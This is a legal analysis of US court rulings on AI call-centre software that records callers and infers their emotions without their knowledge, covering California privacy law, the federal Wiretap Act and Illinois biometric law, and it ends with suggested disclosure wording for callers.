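In *Tate v. VITAS Healthcare Corporation*, Charmaine Tate sued over a call she made to VITAS, a hospice company, about her grandmother. VITAS used software from Invoca to transcribe and classify more than 90,000 calls a year, and the software's terms of service let Invoca use the data to improve its own services. In January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California adopted the capability test and refused to dismiss the case.

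VITAS argued that a separate agreement prevented Invoca from using the data for itself. The court couldn't consider the agreement because at that stage it could look only at the complaint. If the agreement does what VITAS says, it could still help VITAS later, because the capability test depends on what the vendor can do with the calls. The court also held that VITAS could be liable for helping Invoca to listen. That holding supports Gills's case because Gills sued Patagonia and not Talkdesk.

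Google lost a similar motion in *Ambriz v. Google* in February 2025. The plaintiffs had called Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot without knowing that Google was listening and transcribing, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*. Google argued that it only supplied a tool and hadn't trained its AI on the calls. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court rejected both arguments.

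The closest ruling to Patagonia's situation is *Busby v. Invoca, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The satellite television company DISH had told callers that it would monitor and record them "for quality assurance or training purposes", and DirecTV had used similar words. Judge James Donato held that these announcements didn't obtain the callers' consent for Invoca to record them. Patagonia's announcement was almost the same, so a judge who agreed with Donato would probably not accept it as consent to Talkdesk's recording, but the state court that received Gills's complaint doesn't have to follow his ruling.

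Another judge in the same district, Susan Illston, decided *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025) that August. Eliza Taylor had called a Domino's in California to order a pizza. ConverseNow's AI assistant took her order, name, address and credit card number, while she believed that only Domino's was on the line. ConverseNow argued that there is "no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston let both CIPA claims proceed. Because Taylor had also shared her card details, she had alleged enough to show a confidential conversation under section 632. For the section 631 claim, Illston adopted the capability test and found it plausible that ConverseNow had deliberately intercepted the call as it happened.

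ConverseNow's website advertised that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations a month, which supported Taylor's claim that the company used the calls for its own purposes. Illston also relied on an earlier case in which a Capital One customer sued Amazon Web Services over Amazon Connect, the call-centre service whose rules can respond to a customer's negative sentiment. A court in Washington state allowed the CIPA claim to proceed because the terms of service let Amazon use calls to improve its AI.

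Emotion was more prominent in *Valencia v. Invoca*, which concerned calls to the phone company AT&T. Judge Hernán Vera of the Central District of California let the case proceed on 17 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the court accepted a third party's undisclosed phrase spotting, AI conversation analysis and sentiment detection as enough to allege eavesdropping. It places the case in the Southern District, apparently by mistake.

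The ruling doesn't make sentiment detection unlawful in itself. Vera also adopted the capability test and relied on allegations that Invoca used the calls for its own purposes. Invoca could have faced much the same claim even if it had only transcribed the calls. A company that switches off the emotion scores but keeps the same vendor, contract and announcement would therefore still face most of its legal risk in California.

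### Why the callers who sued Talkdesk lost

Rebekka Lien and Jake Seevers sued Talkdesk itself in 2024 after calling Patagonia and the clothing retailer Zumiez, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talkdesk Hit With Class Suit Over Customer Service Software* (2024). Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California dismissed *Lien v. Talkdesk* on 19 February 2025 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court.

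To have standing, a person must have suffered a concrete injury. An invasion of privacy counts only if it closely resembles a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. Verdin, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, explains that Chhabria compared the claim with intrusion upon seclusion. The callers had revealed their phone numbers and asked about shop hours, events and products, which Chhabria held was "simply not private or personal enough". He didn't let them amend the complaint, but Bloomberg Law's *Talkdesk Suit Over Recorded Help Calls Lacks Standing to Proceed* (2025) notes that they could refile the case.

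As Verdin summarises it, Chhabria's reasoning concerns what the callers said, not what software could infer from how they said it. A question about opening hours reveals almost nothing, but a customer may well want to keep private that she sounded anxious when she asked about the returns policy. Lawyers call this an inference harm because it comes from what someone concludes about her. A future plaintiff could argue that the emotion label is the private information. She would have a better chance if she could show that the company had labelled her emotions, which Gills's complaint doesn't clearly do.

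A later appeal ruling, *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), makes standing harder to establish. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that merely recording someone's activity on a website didn't cause a concrete injury. But National Law Review describes a later case against UMG in which Judge Pitts found standing because the company had misrepresented what it did with users' information. Callers could therefore have standing to sue a company that promises not to analyse them and then does so.

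People who call about more sensitive matters than clothes should also find it easier to prove standing. *LegalShield AI Lawsuit Alleges Confidential Communications Are Captured Without Consent* reports on a suit against another Talkdesk customer, LegalShield, which sells legal services. The suit alleges that Talkdesk's AI determines callers' "intent and sentiment". Someone who calls about a divorce or an unpaid debt is likely to say things that a judge would consider private.

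The ruling against Lien and Seevers doesn't decide Gills's case, even though it concerned the same retailer and vendor. The rule on standing comes from the US Constitution's limits on federal courts, and Gills sued in state court.

### The dental patient and the federal Wiretap Act

Megan Lisota's case shows how different the result can be under federal law. She called her dentist, Tru Family Dental, to ask about appointments. Heartland Dental ran some of the dentist's phone services with RingCentral software that transcribed and summarised calls. According to her complaint, RingCentral also analysed tone to help businesses "understand a person's emotional state during a conversation".

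In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), Lindsay Jenkins, a federal judge in Illinois, first held that Lisota had standing. Like Chhabria, Jenkins compared secret listening with intrusion upon seclusion, but she asked only whether the two were similar in kind. Lisota didn't have to show that the intrusion was serious enough to win an ordinary privacy case.

Lisota still lost in January. The federal Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider that intercepts calls "in the ordinary course of its business". Some courts interpret this to include any legitimate business purpose, while others require a link between the interception and the service the provider offers. Jenkins found that RingCentral met even the stricter test because it sold an AI-powered communications platform, not just a phone line, and using calls to improve its algorithms was at least "incidental" to that service.

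The position in California is nearly the opposite. RingCentral benefited from advertising real-time analysis as central to its product, while ConverseNow was hurt by advertising that it learns from calls. A vendor that does both could win under federal law but face a trial under California law over the same call.

The exemption also gives callers little protection if a phone provider can bring emotion analysis within its ordinary business by advertising it. Lisota tried to limit the exemption in an amended complaint in February by alleging that the AI tools were a separate, optional product, according to National Law Review's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026). She also added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion.

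Jenkins dismissed the case again on 24 July 2026, this time without letting Lisota amend it, as Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* reports. Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO* reports that Jenkins rejected the objection that this removed any limit on the exemption, and held that RingCentral's conduct fell "well within" that limit. Her January ruling gives some idea of where the limit might lie, because in it she distinguished RingCentral from companies that had scanned private messages to target advertising. A phone provider that sold callers' mood scores to advertisers would therefore have a much weaker defence.

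The exemption covers only communications providers, so a company that sells emotion analysis as an add-on to someone else's phone system may not qualify. It would probably rely on another rule in the Act, which normally allows interception if one person on the call consents. The seller on the call could give that consent without telling the customer. That rule doesn't apply if the call is intercepted in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

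### What plaintiffs still have to prove

In nearly all of these cases, the judge had to assume that the complaint was true and decide whether it described a violation. The rulings against Google, Invoca and ConverseNow therefore don't establish that these companies misused anyone's call. Jenkins found that the exemption applied even on Lisota's own account of the facts, so she didn't lose for lack of evidence, although both news reports say she "failed to prove" her case.

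Companies have done better in some cases that progressed further. In *Guerra v. Papa John's*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in June 2026 on section 632.7 of CIPA, which covers calls on mobile and cordless phones. She held that the section doesn't require consent to record a call if one side uses an internet phone system, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026). She ruled at summary judgment, without a trial but after both sides had a chance to gather evidence.

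Sections 631 and 632 still apply, so Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) goes too far in presenting the ruling as a fundamental change for corporate call centres. But section 632.7 is useful to customers because it doesn't require the conversation to be confidential. Many call centres now use internet phones, so if other judges agree with Beeler, a customer who only asked about shop hours would lose what may be her best claim.

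Mayer Brown's *CIPA Claims Stumble at Summary Judgment* (2025) describes two section 631 cases that companies won at summary judgment, *Torres v. Prudential Financial* and *Gutierrez v. Converse*. Section 631 covers communications in transit, and both cases concerned websites, where it can be difficult to establish what a vendor's software read and when. A customer could more easily prove that live emotion software analyzed a call in transit, since a score that appears during the call must come from analysis during the call. A section 631 claim is harder to bring against software that analyzes a recording afterwards, as Zoom's did in 2022, though making the recording could still violate section 632.

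### Faces and voices in Illinois

Illinois has a stricter law for biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a biometric identifier, which the Act defines as a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

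It is unsettled whether the Act covers software that measures a face or voice for emotion without trying to identify anyone. The Act covers biometric identifiers, which it lists, and "biometric information", which must be "used to identify an individual". Those words don't appear in the list of identifiers. A customer can therefore argue that the Act applies whenever a company scans the geometry of her face, whatever it does with the scan. The company can answer that something which can't identify anyone is not an "identifier" in any ordinary sense.

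In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta in *Zellmer v. Meta*, holding that Illinois's biometric privacy law covers a face scan only if it can identify someone. That ruling doesn't bind courts in Illinois. The same year, a federal judge there let job applicants continue a suit against HireVue over software that analysed their faces in video interviews, although it was meant to assess them, not identify them. In 2022 another federal judge in Illinois allowed a claim that McDonald's collected voiceprints at a drive-through, where its voice assistant allegedly used features such as pitch to work out customers' age and accent. Both judges were ruling only on the complaint, so neither decided what the software actually collected.

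If the test is whether the data could identify someone, the answer depends largely on how the system is built. A single measure of loudness couldn't identify a caller. But many emotion systems start with a large speech model that turns a voice into a long list of numbers, which can often distinguish one speaker from another. A vendor that keeps these lists may therefore hold data that could identify people, even if it uses them only to estimate mood.

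Uniphore's current software is a much clearer case because it matches faces to names. A seller who uses it with a buyer in Illinois would be wise to first get a written release, which the buyer can sign electronically. The Act doesn't cover software that analyses only a transcript, and it exempts most banks. Lisota compared her case with biometric claims, but Jenkins replied in a footnote that the comparison was difficult because biometric data is uniquely personal and people can't change it.

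### Rules that mention emotion

Neither CIPA nor the federal Wiretap Act mentions emotions. Some newer state rules do, but they offer little help to a customer on a sales call. California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to assess the risks before they use personal information to train emotion recognition technology. This requirement could apply to a vendor that trains its software on recorded calls. The vendor would have to write down the risks, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to tell the caller what the software has concluded about her.

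Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The law doesn't apply to sales, so a car dealer in Illinois can still use software to find out whether a customer sounds anxious if he complies with the state's biometric and recording laws.

Other laws could apply to emotion analysis even if they don't mention it. New York now requires many businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set her price. This might cover a discount that depends on a mood score, though lawmakers were mainly concerned with data such as shopping history and location. California, Colorado and Utah also require some bots to disclose that they are not human, according to Wilson Sonsini, but that disclosure doesn't tell a caller that the bot is measuring her voice.

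### What a caller would need to hear

The California rulings make it fairly clear that "this call may be recorded" leaves out important information. Farley and Saladrigas expect courts to ask whether callers knew that an outside vendor was taking part live and what kind of AI analysis it was doing. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that use AI agents to announce at the start of a call that they are recording it and that the agent is an AI assistant. The firm also advises them either to stop the vendor from using the recordings to improve its products or to tell callers that a third party operates the agent, and warns that some courts may require both.

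A company could follow this advice without mentioning emotion. If Patagonia had told Gills, "Our supplier Talkdesk records and analyses this call, and uses it to improve its products," it would have answered most of her complaint. In 2006 the California Supreme Court indicated that a business can normally comply with the recording rule by announcing the recording at the start of the call. A caller who then stays on the line doesn't have to say yes or press a key, as she would to give valid consent in Europe. But "analyses" could mean counting how often customers mention zips, so Gills still wouldn't have known that software might be inferring her mood.

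For her to know, the announcement would have to say that software estimates how she feels, what it uses to do this, and who sees the result. For example:

"Talkdesk, an outside company, is recording this call. Its software estimates your mood from your words and voice, and our staff see the result as you speak. Talkdesk also uses calls to improve its products. You can press 2 to turn this off."

The announcement takes about 16 seconds to read aloud. If the score could affect a discount or the choice of product, the announcement should mention that, because many customers would object to it more than to the analysis itself. Phrases such as "conversation intelligence" or "to improve your experience" would save a few seconds, but she wouldn't learn anything about emotions from them.

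The announcement has to come before the software starts analysing the customer. A privacy policy on a website is a poor substitute, since someone who rings a number on a receipt may never visit the site. American law doesn't generally require the last sentence of the example, which gives her a way to refuse. Without it, a customer who dislikes the analysis has to hang up, even though she may need to reach the company to return a faulty jacket or dispute a charge. If the company offers the choice, pressing 2 must stop the analysis. The ruling against UMG suggests that a caller who was misled could have a stronger case than one who was told nothing.
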